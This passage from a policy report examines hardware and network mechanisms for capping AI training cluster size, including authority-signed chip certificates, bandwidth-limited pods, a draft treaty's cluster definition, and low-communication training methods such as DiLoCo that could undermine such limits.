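6. The recipients decrypt the session key, and can check that the sender also has approval.
7. They load the session key into their decryption hardware, and the data starts to flow.

Public-key encryption is slow, so the chips use it only to share session keys. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. However, a compromised chip has the session key of every chip that sends to it, so it can read or forge their traffic. To make forgery harder, senders could occasionally use their private keys to sign a digest of what they have sent.

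In another version of step 3, each guarantee processor looks up the public keys in a local table. This still keeps eavesdroppers out, but nobody outside the cluster approves its size.

Encryption also can't limit what a chip sends unencrypted, and a chip that answers requests has to send readable text. An adjustable cap therefore needs a low limit on unencrypted traffic, just as a fixed set does.

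### From 64 chips to 512 and back

Suppose an operator owns 512 H100s in 64 servers and has a cap of 64 chips. It runs finished models on eight separate groups of 64 and now wants to train a model on all 512 chips for 30 days.

The authority signs a certificate that names the 512 chips, sets the cap at 512, and includes a serial number and an expiry date. The operator can load it from a memory stick, since its authenticity depends only on the signature. Each chip checks the signature, confirms that the serial number is higher than its last certificate's, and erases its old session keys. The chips then form a new cluster by following the steps above, with the certificate as their approval.

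If every chip can send to every other chip in its group, the eight groups of 64 have 8 × 64 × 63 = 32,256 one-way connections, and the cluster of 512 has 512 × 511 = 261,632. Each connection requires an encrypted copy of a session key. The chips make these copies only when they form the cluster, and the operator can reduce how many are needed by declaring only the connections its program uses.

When the certificate expires after 30 days, the chips erase their session keys again and will form only groups of 64. An expiry date works better than an order to lower the cap, because an owner who wanted to keep the larger cluster could block the order by unplugging a cable. The serial number stops the owner from reloading the old certificate.

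Expiry requires a clock that the owner can't change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a secure real-time clock or a counter of the chip's working cycles. With a counter, an owner could save up unused time by leaving chips idle.

Lowering the cap doesn't take away what the operator has already trained. The 512 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, can do about 5.25 × 10²³ operations in 30 days, compared with 6.6 × 10²² for a group of 64. The operator can save its progress and continue if it gets another certificate. Nineteen such periods would bring the total to about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so the authority has to track the total time it has allowed as well as the number of chips.

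### Why the limit is hard to place

O'Gara and colleagues describe the cap as a limit on how many chips each chip can communicate with. Taken literally, this would not cap the cluster's size, because each chip in the ring from the first section communicates with only two neighbours, whether the ring has eight chips or 100,000.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay in favour of prohibiting superhuman general-purpose AI, proposes giving each chip a list of the chips it can connect to. Overlapping lists have the same problem. If chip A lists B and B lists C, data can travel from A to C and onwards. The lists cap the cluster only if all the chips in a group have the same one. The certificate in the example ensures this by naming every member.

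The size of a cluster is therefore a property of the whole network. This creates the same difficulty as with fixed sets. A single device has information only about its own connections, while software that manages the whole cluster, such as Nvidia's UFM, is easier for an owner to alter. Data centres also combine equipment and software from several suppliers, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could adapt all of it.

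Having an outside authority supply the keys avoids much of this problem. The authority has the full list of members and counts them, so each chip only has to refuse connections to chips for which it has no approved key. The disadvantage is that the authority learns the size and membership of every cluster it approves.

### Options for the hardware

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares several components that could perform the guarantee processor's functions. The table applies the comparison to a cap on cluster size.

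| Where the limit sits | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small processors on the AI chip | close to the links and hard to reach | proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them |
| The chip's memory | direct access to the model's data | little or no programmable logic at present |
| Network card | carries the traffic between servers and can encrypt it | NVLink traffic bypasses it |
| Server control module | easy to replace with a secure version | off the main data path, so easier to deceive |
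| Software on the server's main processor | quick to introduce | can't stop the owner from running other software |

According to the report, the network card is the most promising component for developers outside the chip companies. Amazon already uses its own network cards to isolate customers. To enforce a cap, however, a network card can only admit or exclude whole NVLink groups. In the example, each group is a server of eight chips, so caps of 64 and 512 both work. With Nvidia's 72-chip racks, a network card could not enforce a cap of 64. This limitation hardly matters if the cap is in the thousands.

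A bigger problem is that the owner can replace the network card with an ordinary one. To prevent this, the secure enclosure has to include the card, or the AI chip has to reject any other card.

Building the mechanism into the AI chip would be more secure but would take longer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips are no longer useful for training the most advanced models. New firmware or add-on parts could be in use within two to four years if they fit easily into existing machines. But firmware relies on the chip's existing protection. An attacker may be able to make the chip accept false firmware by disturbing its voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature.

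Designers also have to choose between one protected processor and many small security blocks. Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure, and that the overhead of routing all of a chip's data through it is still unknown. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ansari objects that these blocks are exposed across the chip's surface. They would also switch the chip's processing on or off, so a designer would have to adapt them to control links.

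### The encryption hardware in AI chips

Encrypting all NVLink traffic costs less than one might expect. An H100 exchanges up to 900 GB/s over NVLink, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* assumes about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. This comes to

900 × 10⁹ × 75 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹³ operations per second,

or about 3% of the chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. A dedicated circuit could do this without taking time from the model. It can also prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, which keeps the delay close to zero.

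Nvidia already includes encryption circuits for confidential computing, which protects customers' data from the machines' operator. The H100's circuits encrypt traffic over PCI Express but not NVLink. For servers with eight H100s or H200s, Nvidia offers a mode that produces signed reports on the GPUs and the four switches between them, but leaves NVLink unencrypted.

The Blackwell generation added encryption circuits for NVLink. Nvidia claims nearly the same throughput with encryption as without, and supports encryption for up to eight B200 or B300 chips. The feature was not ready when customers first received the B200. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user found that NVLink didn't work in confidential mode. Nvidia promised a later driver, and the user then reported that eight-GPU systems worked with version 590.

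Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a B200 server with the whole confidential mode on and off. When they configured the system correctly, turning the mode on made it generate answers only a few per cent more slowly. They tested a single server, so the result doesn't show how much encryption would slow a cluster of thousands.

Rubin, the current generation, extends the protection to a full rack. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production. Network cards can encrypt the traffic between racks, so much of the hardware for encrypted clusters is on the market.

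Confidential computing is not set up to enforce a cap, though, because the customer decides whether to turn on the encryption and how many chips to include. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor, lists secure groups of one, two, four or eight Blackwell chips. To enforce a cap, a chip would have to refuse all unencrypted links above the low limit for outside communication and accept only keys that the authority had approved. That would require different firmware and much better protection against the chip's owner.

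### Who can change the cap

Aguirre calls the holder of this power a "governor" and expects it to be the company that sells the chips unless someone arranges otherwise. A manufacturer could start soonest because it already holds the keys that sign its firmware, but it earns money from customers who want larger clusters. A regulator has less reason to give in to those customers, although foreign customers may not trust it.

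Several governments could also share the authority to change the cap. Aguirre suggests that chips could require signatures from *k* of *n* governors before they continue to work, and a cap could use the same method. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a short program for checking such signatures. An attacker would need *k* stolen keys to raise the cap, and *n* − *k* + 1 governors could block a change by refusing to sign. With five governments and three required signatures, an attacker needs three keys, and three governments can block a change. If all five have to sign, the attacker needs five keys, but any one government can block a change.

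The required number of signatures can depend on the change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to change a value within a set range. For example, three of the five governments might be enough to set a cap anywhere from 64 to 512, while a higher cap would require four.

Aguirre outlines how such an authority could develop. The United States would first require manufacturers to build in the controls. Clusters above 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote governor. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if that proved safe. Aguirre mainly proposes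 limiting the total computation behind a model and the speed at which it runs. Restricting connections is one way to enforce the speed limit.

Governments that share the keys must also trust the hardware that checks them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict another bloc's chips. They suggest passing everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if the outputs differ. Neither bloc could secretly raise a cap alone, but either could shut down the chips by making its processor produce a wrong output.

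### Flexibility and the power that comes with it

Regulators don't know how large a cluster can safely be, and the safe size changes. A fixed set of chips forces them to guess a limit for the whole life of the hardware, whereas an adjustable cap lets them start low and raise the limit for operators who show a good reason. Operators can also replace broken chips by getting a new list of member chips, and a cloud company can rent the same chips to customers with different caps.

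If the cap can be raised remotely, someone who stole enough signing keys could enlarge clusters anywhere without opening any machines. O'Gara and colleagues list false instructions to raise the cap as a possible attack. They leave open whether remote changes can be allowed without making the system easy for attackers with moderate resources to bypass. Requiring several signatures helps against stolen keys, but not against a flaw in the code that checks the signatures.

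The power to lower the cap also gives a government political leverage. In 2025 the US government signalled that it might allow H20 sales to China as part of a trade truce. A government that controlled the caps could put similar pressure on customers who had already bought their chips. Even if no government meant to apply pressure, a technical fault or a deadlock among the signatories could let certificates expire and break up clusters during a training run.

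Aguirre expects objections about surveillance and concedes that such a system would look much like nationalising computing power. He proposes limiting the reports to usage data and letting outsiders inspect the software. A certificate that lasts for months also reveals less than a request before every job, and operators can load it through a one-way connection that lets no data out.

A guaranteed minimum would reduce the political risk more directly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses a basic level of use that nobody can revoke, but finds that this level is hard to set, because one that is too high weakens the controls and one that is too low protects nobody. Nobody could fix a security flaw in the guarantee without the users' cooperation, either.

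A useful guaranteed minimum seems easier to find for a cap on cluster size than for a licence that controls the whole chip. If every owner could always link 64 chips, a hospital could keep running its models through any dispute, but 64 H100s would still need more than 12 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) also favours gradual restriction over a complete shutdown, which would disrupt harmless work. In its simulations, adjustable limits on a chip's internal memory system cut performance by up to 80%. That method slows each chip, whereas a cap with a guaranteed minimum restricts only cluster size and leaves every chip at full speed.

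## Limits imposed by data-centre network equipment

Fixed sets and adjustable caps both need chips that check what they are connected to, and no chip on sale does this for a regulator. In their November 2024 report on verifying AI agreements, Scher and Thiergart propose limiting communication through the data centre's cables and switches instead. Inspectors could apply this limit to chips already in use.

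The idea comes from the fixed set, but it has to work under harder conditions than an export rule. In this setting, two governments, such as those of the United States and China, have agreed not to train models above a certain size, but they don't trust each other, and each might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Scher and Thiergart therefore look for measures that would make a forbidden training run take at least 100 times as long.

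### Pods with a slow way out

The operator groups the chips into pods of, for example, 128. All traffic in or out of a pod goes through special equipment with a physical switch that sets the bandwidth to either about 1 Mb/s or the usual 400 Gb/s. The switch has to be easy to see, so that an inspector or a security camera can check its position. Ordinary slow cables would not restrict traffic enough, because even standard Ethernet carries at least 1 Gb/s.

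Inspectors would visit at random and rely on cameras between visits. They would also have to monitor the supply of approved equipment, since someone could build a "slow" cable that carries more than its rating. They would not need to see the operator's code, data or model, or a complete log of what the chips had done, because no pod could have contributed much to a large training run, whatever it was doing.

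The figure of 128 comes from Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. Each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s for most of the training. About ten chips can hold such a model and answer requests, but larger pods answer them more efficiently. A government that also wanted to restrict the use of very large models could choose much smaller pods. Stored at 16 bits each, Llama's parameters do not fit into the memory of eight H100s, so a pod of four could not run the model efficiently.

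### How much data training sends

Suppose that every pod trains its own copy of Llama on part of the batch. After each step, it has to combine its gradient with those of the other pods. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient takes up about 812 GB by Scher and Thiergart's figures. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs

812 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

A simple calculation gives a figure close to the 6.2 seconds. In each step, a pod processes 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, the step requires 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which 128 H100s at 40% of their peak speed complete in 6.3 seconds.

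Several assumptions make 131 GB/s too low. That is the cautious direction, because the limit has to stay below what a cheater needs:

- A central server adds up the gradients, so each pod sends its gradient once and receives the average once. In a ring, each pod would send nearly twice as much.
- The gradients use 16 bits per number. With 32 bits, the traffic would double.
- The chips keep computing during the exchange, so the transfer can take the full 6.2 seconds. If they had to wait for it, they would need a faster connection to avoid losing time.

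The assumption about batch size errs in the other direction. A pod that processes twice as many tokens before each synchronisation needs only half the bandwidth. A cheater could therefore use a larger batch, although beyond some point this makes training less efficient.

The size of the model hardly matters, because a model with twice as many parameters has twice the gradient but also takes twice as long per step. If a pod does *R* operations per second and processes *T* tokens per step, a dense model with *N* parameters needs

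2*N* / (6*NT* / *R*) = *R* / (3*T*) bytes per second.

The calculation therefore applies to other dense models as well as Llama. The required bandwidth grows with chip speed and is higher for mixture-of-experts models, which synchronise all their parameters but use only some of them for each token.

### How much data answers need

Meta reported that 16 GPUs running Llama could process about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. Scher and Thiergart scale this up to 40,000 tokens per second for a pod of 128. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and the prompts take up 85 KB/s. The 16 GPUs generate about 1,000 tokens per second, which scales to 8,000 for the pod, so the answers take up 17 KB/s.

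The bandwidth for gradients is about 1.5 million times the bandwidth for prompts. The whole design rests on this gap.

The 85 KB/s figure is too high in two respects. It assumes that the pod spends nearly all its time reading, which is faster than writing, and it ignores compression. Scher and Thiergart think compression could reduce text to less than one bit per token, which seems optimistic for new text, but even a modest reduction would lower the figure. The figure is probably too low in another respect, because each chip may handle more tokens in a pod of 128 than in a group of 16. Scher and Thiergart call this a major source of error. Faster chips raise the figure further.

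### From the gap to 1 Mb/s

A cheater using a slow connection would change how its pods synchronise so that they send less data. Based on experiments with smaller models, Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could synchronise 100 times less often and compress what they send by a factor of 100. Each pod would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so multiplying them may overstate what a cheater could do in 2024. The result may also understate what later methods could achieve.

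| Traffic of a 128-chip pod | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Training with ordinary synchronisation | 131 GB/s |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s |
| Reading prompts | 85 KB/s |
| Generating answers | 17 KB/s |

A pod needs 13.1 MB/s to send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds. The proposed limit of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, is about a hundredth of that, so sending the 8.12 GB would take 18 hours.

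This leaves little room for error. The allowance for low-communication methods shrinks the gap from 1.5 million times to about 150 times, and the goal of a hundredfold slowdown uses up most of the rest. The limit is only 47% above the estimated traffic for prompts, so a regulator could not lower it much without slowing ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart offer this limit only as an illustration, but it is already 8,000 times stricter than the 1 GB/s in the Bureau of Industry and Security's example for fixed sets.

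### Splitting one model between pods

A cheater could also use pipeline parallelism, with a different part of the model in each pod. The pods would then exchange activations instead of gradients for the whole model, which would bring the amount of traffic much closer to that of ordinary tokens. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would still be at least 1,000 times larger.

In their example, an operator claims to be answering requests with 128 pods of 128 H100s but is secretly training one very deep model across all of them. To favour the cheater, they assume that only 5,000 numbers represent each token between pods, compared with 16,384 in Llama. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 10 KB, so the connection carries

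125 KB/s / 10 KB = 12.5 tokens per second.

Even if the operator could compress the activations by a factor of 100, the rate would be only 1,250 tokens per second. At that rate, training on the 14.8 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V3 would take about 375 years.

Scher and Thiergart compare the 1,250 tokens per second with the 2.6 million in Llama's training and conclude that the cheater would be about 2,000 times slower. This overstates the effect of the limit, because such a deep model would train slowly on any network. If the part in each pod were as large as Llama, the same chips would process only about 20,000 tokens per second even with unlimited bandwidth. The limit would then slow training by a factor of 16, or about 33 counting the gradients that a pod in the middle also has to send back. Both figures are well below the hundredfold goal, but they assume that activations can be compressed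 far more than may be possible.

### Loading the model

At 125 KB/s, loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest switching to high speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, loading the model would take 16 seconds.

The high-speed periods are a weak point, because a gradient is as large as the model and could leave the pod in the same 16 seconds. Pods that synchronised only during these periods would have to train for nearly 28,000 steps between synchronisations, compared with 100 under the allowance above. Training with such long gaps may not work well, but a regulator should not rely on that. Equipment that let data in but not out during these periods would be safer, since the pods could not send out their gradients at high speed. Scher and Thiergart leave the details to future work.

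### What the limit would cost

The calculation covers only text. A single high-definition video stream takes about 5 Mb/s, five times the allowance for a whole pod, and images would also be a problem. One solution is to restrict most pods to text and have inspectors watch the others more closely. Another is to limit only what leaves the pod, so that users could still send images to a model that answers in text.

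Physical security could be expensive. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 Mb/s (62.5 MB/s), roughly the speed of a 5G phone, might be enough to include a pod in a distributed training run. That is nearly five times what their low-communication example needs. A small hidden radio could therefore bypass the limit, so they suggest surrounding each pod with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

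A slow connection also makes it harder to steal the model. At 125 KB/s, copying Llama's parameters takes 75 days, or about five days if the thief compresses them to one bit each. The high-speed periods would remove this protection unless the connection allowed only incoming data during them.

The limit is easy to reverse. If governments later decided that large training runs were safe, operators could turn the switches. But a government that left the agreement could do the same, and although inspectors would notice, they could not stop it. Scher and Thiergart cite the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement as an example of changing priorities. A fixed set would be harder to undo, though they doubt that any mechanism in the chips could withstand years of open effort by a state.

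Changes in training could also make the limit less effective. Developers increasingly use models to generate training data for other models. If generating data came to take up most of the computing, each pod could do it independently, and the traffic would look much like that from answering requests. The limit would then slow only the rest of the work.

### How soon it could be ready

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of network limits as "high", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle. They expect the limits to take less than two years, although a table in the same report gives less than one year. Their estimates assume a political effort comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They describe their assumptions as very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

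In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. They also give the shorter estimate, less than one year, for limits on chip networking, but this is not independent confirmation because they cite Scher and Thiergart's table as the source. Their own assessment is less favourable. They rate resistance to tampering as medium and expect only modest benefits in the near term, because training methods need less and less communication. They would use network limits only together with mechanisms that track or limit the total amount of computing.

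Ansari grades infrastructure limits as "near-term", which also suggests that the basic engineering is not the main difficulty. Operators could start by unplugging cables. It would take longer to develop tamper-resistant switches, search pods for hidden radios and agree on a limit that leaves the chips useful.

### Lucid Computing's inference pods

In 2026 Lucid Computing, a company that sells verification technology, proposed a more elaborate version in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. The design limits each pod's memory and storage as well as its connection to the outside, and distributes requests among the pods at random. It is meant to let data centres run today's models while making it uneconomical to train one ten times as large.

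The example pod is a rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. It is sized to run a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion parameters, the company's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. The rack has 30.5 TB of fast memory, of which 13.5 TB is attached to the GPUs, and 4 TB of fast storage. At 8 bits each, the model's parameters take up 6 TB, so they fit easily in the GPUs' memory.

Lucid Computing assumes that training takes 8 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 60 trillion parameters needs 480 TB. This would fill the GPU memory of 36 racks, or all the fast memory of 16 racks. Most low-communication methods require each group of chips to hold a complete copy of the model. A cheater using one of these methods would have to spread each copy over many racks, and the constant traffic within the copy would cross the slow connections between them.

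Lucid Computing recommends a much faster connection than Scher and Thiergart's, with a limit of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction for each rack, averaged over a minute. The company calculates that a rack can read up to 450,000 tokens per second, which at four bytes per token is 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and other overhead. The limit also leaves room for prompts with many images, which could need 30 to 60 MB/s.

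The figure of 450,000 tokens per second seems to be based on Nvidia's speed for sparse matrices, which is about twice the speed for dense ones. Even 225,000 tokens per second would need 478 KB/s at 17 bits per token, nearly four times Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s). Their limit is therefore too strict for such a rack running at full capacity, at least without compression.

### What the random router adds

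Because its bandwidth limit is so loose, Lucid Computing's design depends heavily on the router. Users cannot choose which rack answers them, and racks cannot contact one another directly. If a cheater tries to pass activations to a rack that holds the next part of the model, the router will usually deliver them to the wrong rack, where they still use up part of that rack's incoming allowance.

The company's estimate for a model split over 16 racks works as follows:

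1. Each token crosses 15 boundaries between racks in the forward pass and 15 in the backward pass. Each crossing takes about 32 KB, for a total of about 1 MB.
2. At 125 MB/s, this allows about 127 tokens per second for each rack. Without the limit, the company's figure is 12,000, so training becomes 94 times slower.
3. Only one rack in 16 can use any given delivery. The router therefore makes training another 16 times slower, for a total factor of about 1,500.
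4. If the cheater compresses the activations to a quarter of their size, the factor falls to just under 380.

This last case is the basis for the company's claim that training would be at least 350 times slower. The bandwidth limit contributes a factor of only 24, and the router contributes the rest. The figure of 12,000 tokens per second seems to be based on the sparse-matrix speed. With the dense speed, all the slowdowns would be half as large, so the total would be about 190.

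An operator who could choose which racks share a router could avoid the extra factor of 16 by putting racks that hold the same part of the model behind the same router, so that any of them could use the data delivered. Lucid Computing considers this the most important remaining risk and recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After each reshuffle, a cheater would need 30 to 70 hours to move the training data back into place through the slow connections.

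The company states that an AI research tool based on Claude produced the analysis behind these figures. Others can reproduce the arithmetic, but nobody has built the system or let experts attack it. Lucid Computing plans to build a prototype for such tests. Until then, the slowdowns are only calculations, and the company that produced them has a commercial interest in the result.

Operators would also have to reorganise how they run models, because a pod could only receive requests and return answers. Web searches and code execution would have to happen elsewhere, and each result would come back as a new request, often to a different rack, which would have to process the whole conversation again. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers. But developers would not have to show a verifier their model or users' data, which they might have to do if inspectors checked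 the work by repeating some of it. Two governments that distrust each other's equipment could each install their own limiter on the same cable.

The design does not cover fine-tuning or other training within one rack. Lucid Computing maintains that the limit and the router would still keep an operator from spreading such training efficiently over many racks, but judging by Scher and Thiergart's figures, an operator probably could. A rack of 72 GB200s is about 1.4 times as fast as 128 H100s, so low-communication training of Llama would need less than 20 MB/s per rack, far below the 125 MB/s allowed. The router would hardly interfere, because every rack would hold a complete copy of the model and need the same update. The same applies to any dense model that fits into a rack's GPU memory, which holds up to about 1.7 trillion parameters at 8 bytes each. The design might prevent a tenfold jump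 in model size, but an operator could still train large new models smaller than that.

### Bandwidth in a draft treaty

A treaty can also use bandwidth to define what counts as a cluster. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. It also requires governments to put every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it.

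Under the draft, chips form a networked cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the combined bandwidth between their separate machines exceeds 25 Gb/s;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

The draft uses 25 Gb/s to help define a cluster, not to cap bandwidth. Separate machines connected at more than this speed can count as one cluster, which then has to be monitored. Scher and colleagues chose a figure above the speed of internet connections outside data centres so that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident. The definition does not specify whether to count bandwidth in one direction or both.

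The threshold of 25 Gb/s (about 3.1 GB/s) is 25,000 times the limit in the 2024 report, which Aaron Scher also co-wrote. Low-communication training could easily stay below this threshold. The third condition would still cover groups of chips in different buildings that train one model together, whatever their connection speed. But to apply it, inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing, which they cannot tell from a cable's rating.

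Scher and colleagues therefore also rely on the memory limit to hinder secret distributed training. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to train a model with about 160 billion parameters at 8 bytes each. A larger model would not fit into one unmonitored group, so its owner would have to split every copy across groups, as in Lucid Computing's example. Governments would have to submit a register of the chips and interconnects in the monitored clusters and update it at least every 90 days.

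## Training over slow links and what it does to the caps

A low limit on the bandwidth between pods prevents joint training only if the pods have to exchange a lot of data, as they do in ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on computers that synchronise after every step over home connections with 60 Mb/s upload speeds. Each synchronisation would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

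Low-communication training shortens this greatly by having the computers synchronise less often, compress the data they send, or both. These methods already defeat the limit of 1 GB/s per pod in BIS's example for fixed sets, but not yet the limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

### How DiLoCo works

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted federated averaging, an older technique in which separate groups of computers train copies of a model and average them from time to time. One round of DiLoCo goes as follows:

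1. All *M* pods start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each pod trains its own copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes).
3. Each pod *m* subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives the difference Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The pods average their differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / *M*.
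5. A second, outer optimiser uses Δ to update θ, and all the pods start the next round from the result.

If the outer optimiser simply subtracted Δ from θ, the new model would be the average of the pods' models. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. It keeps a running total *v* and updates it and the model like this:

new *v* = μ*v* + Δ

new θ = θ − η(Δ + μ × new *v*)

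Here μ determines how much of the earlier movement carries over, and η is the outer learning rate. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and one pod moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. Plain averaging would set it to 0.92. With μ = 0.9, η = 0.6 and a running total of 0.10 from earlier rounds, the outer optimiser sets it to 0.86, because it moves further in a direction that has persisted over several rounds.

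The differences contain one number per parameter, so they are as large as a gradient. DiLoCo saves bandwidth because the pods send them only once every *H* steps.

Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with 150 million parameters. Eight workers started from a partly trained model and trained it for another 64,000 steps, synchronising every 500 steps. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The experiment tested the algorithm, not a particular slow connection. The largest model in the paper had only 400 million parameters.

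OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version, followed in 2024. It scaled the method to models with 1.1 billion parameters, with results comparable to ordinary training, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025).

### Sending less data

Other researchers had concentrated on making each exchange smaller, either by storing each number in fewer bits (quantisation) or by sending only some of the numbers (sparsification). Both methods lose information. To limit the damage, a computer can keep a record of what it has left out and add it to the next exchange, which is called error feedback.

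CocktailSGD (2023) combined quantisation and sparsification to compress gradients by a factor of up to 117. It was used to fine-tune, or further train, finished models with up to 20 billion parameters, which is an easier test than training a model from scratch.

SWARM, also from 2023, uses pipeline parallelism, so the computers exchange activations instead of gradients. Its developers tested it over 500 Mb/s links. Epoch AI points out that wide models suit this approach because computation grows faster with width than traffic does. The company Pluralis Research later restricted the activations to a form up to 100 times smaller and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. Scher and Thiergart had assumed the same hundredfold compression in their example of a model split between pods. That assumption now looks less generous to the cheater than it did in 2024, although nobody has shown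 such compression for a frontier-size model.

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, addresses a different weakness. DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends it all at once, so the pods wait while it travels. For example, the 128-chip pod from the previous section takes 6.2 seconds per step to train Llama 3.1 405B and has 812 GB to send. If it synchronises every 100 steps over a 1.31 GB/s link, it computes for 620 seconds and then waits at least another 620.

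*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how Streaming DiLoCo avoids the wait. It divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises each at a different time. With 24 fragments, the Llama pod would send 34 GB about every 26 seconds. The pod keeps training while a fragment is in transit and receives the combined version a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. According to Epoch AI, these changes, together with 4-bit numbers, reduce the bandwidth needed to about a hundredth of what ordinary training requires.

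### The cost of adding copies

Charles and colleagues measured how much quality DiLoCo loses as models grow. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one to eight copies of each model that synchronised every 30 steps. They calculated training times for networks of different speeds but did not train over slow links.

With eight copies, the smallest model's loss (its prediction error on new text) was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training, but the largest model's was only 1.1% higher. With two copies, the largest model did slightly better than with ordinary training. The researchers then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters to check the trend, and DiLoCo again did better than ordinary training, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

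The comparison with ordinary training makes DiLoCo look slightly better than it should. DiLoCo with a single copy saves no communication, but it still beats ordinary training because of the outer optimiser's momentum, which a developer with fast links could also use. With DiLoCo, using eight copies instead of one raises the 2.4-billion-parameter model's loss by 1.5%.

A 1.5% difference in loss is equivalent to a substantial difference in computing power, because the loss falls very slowly as developers add computing power. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight harms the model as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in copies has the same effect, then *M* copies need about *M*^0.195 times as much computation to reach the same quality, which is six times as much for 10,000 copies. This estimate extrapolates very far from a measurement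 on at most eight copies.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the method with eight workers training a 1.5-billion-parameter model over slow 100 Mb/s links. The workers synchronised every 100 steps and spent only 36% of the time computing. With 16 workers the share fell to 21%, though doubling the link speed raised it to 34%.

The eight workers could synchronise less often, but the model suffered:

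| Steps between synchronisations | Time spent computing at 100 Mb/s | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.17 |

This is a much steeper loss than Douillard and colleagues found in 2023. The runs covered only 10 billion tokens, so workers that synchronised every 1,000 steps probably combined their results just a few times. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a cheater can raise the number of local steps without degrading the model.

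### The largest runs

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens over the internet, using up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers synchronised every 100 steps and sent 8-bit numbers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the servers computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so they were computing 82% of the time. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of computing to train, so the slow links had not ruined the model.

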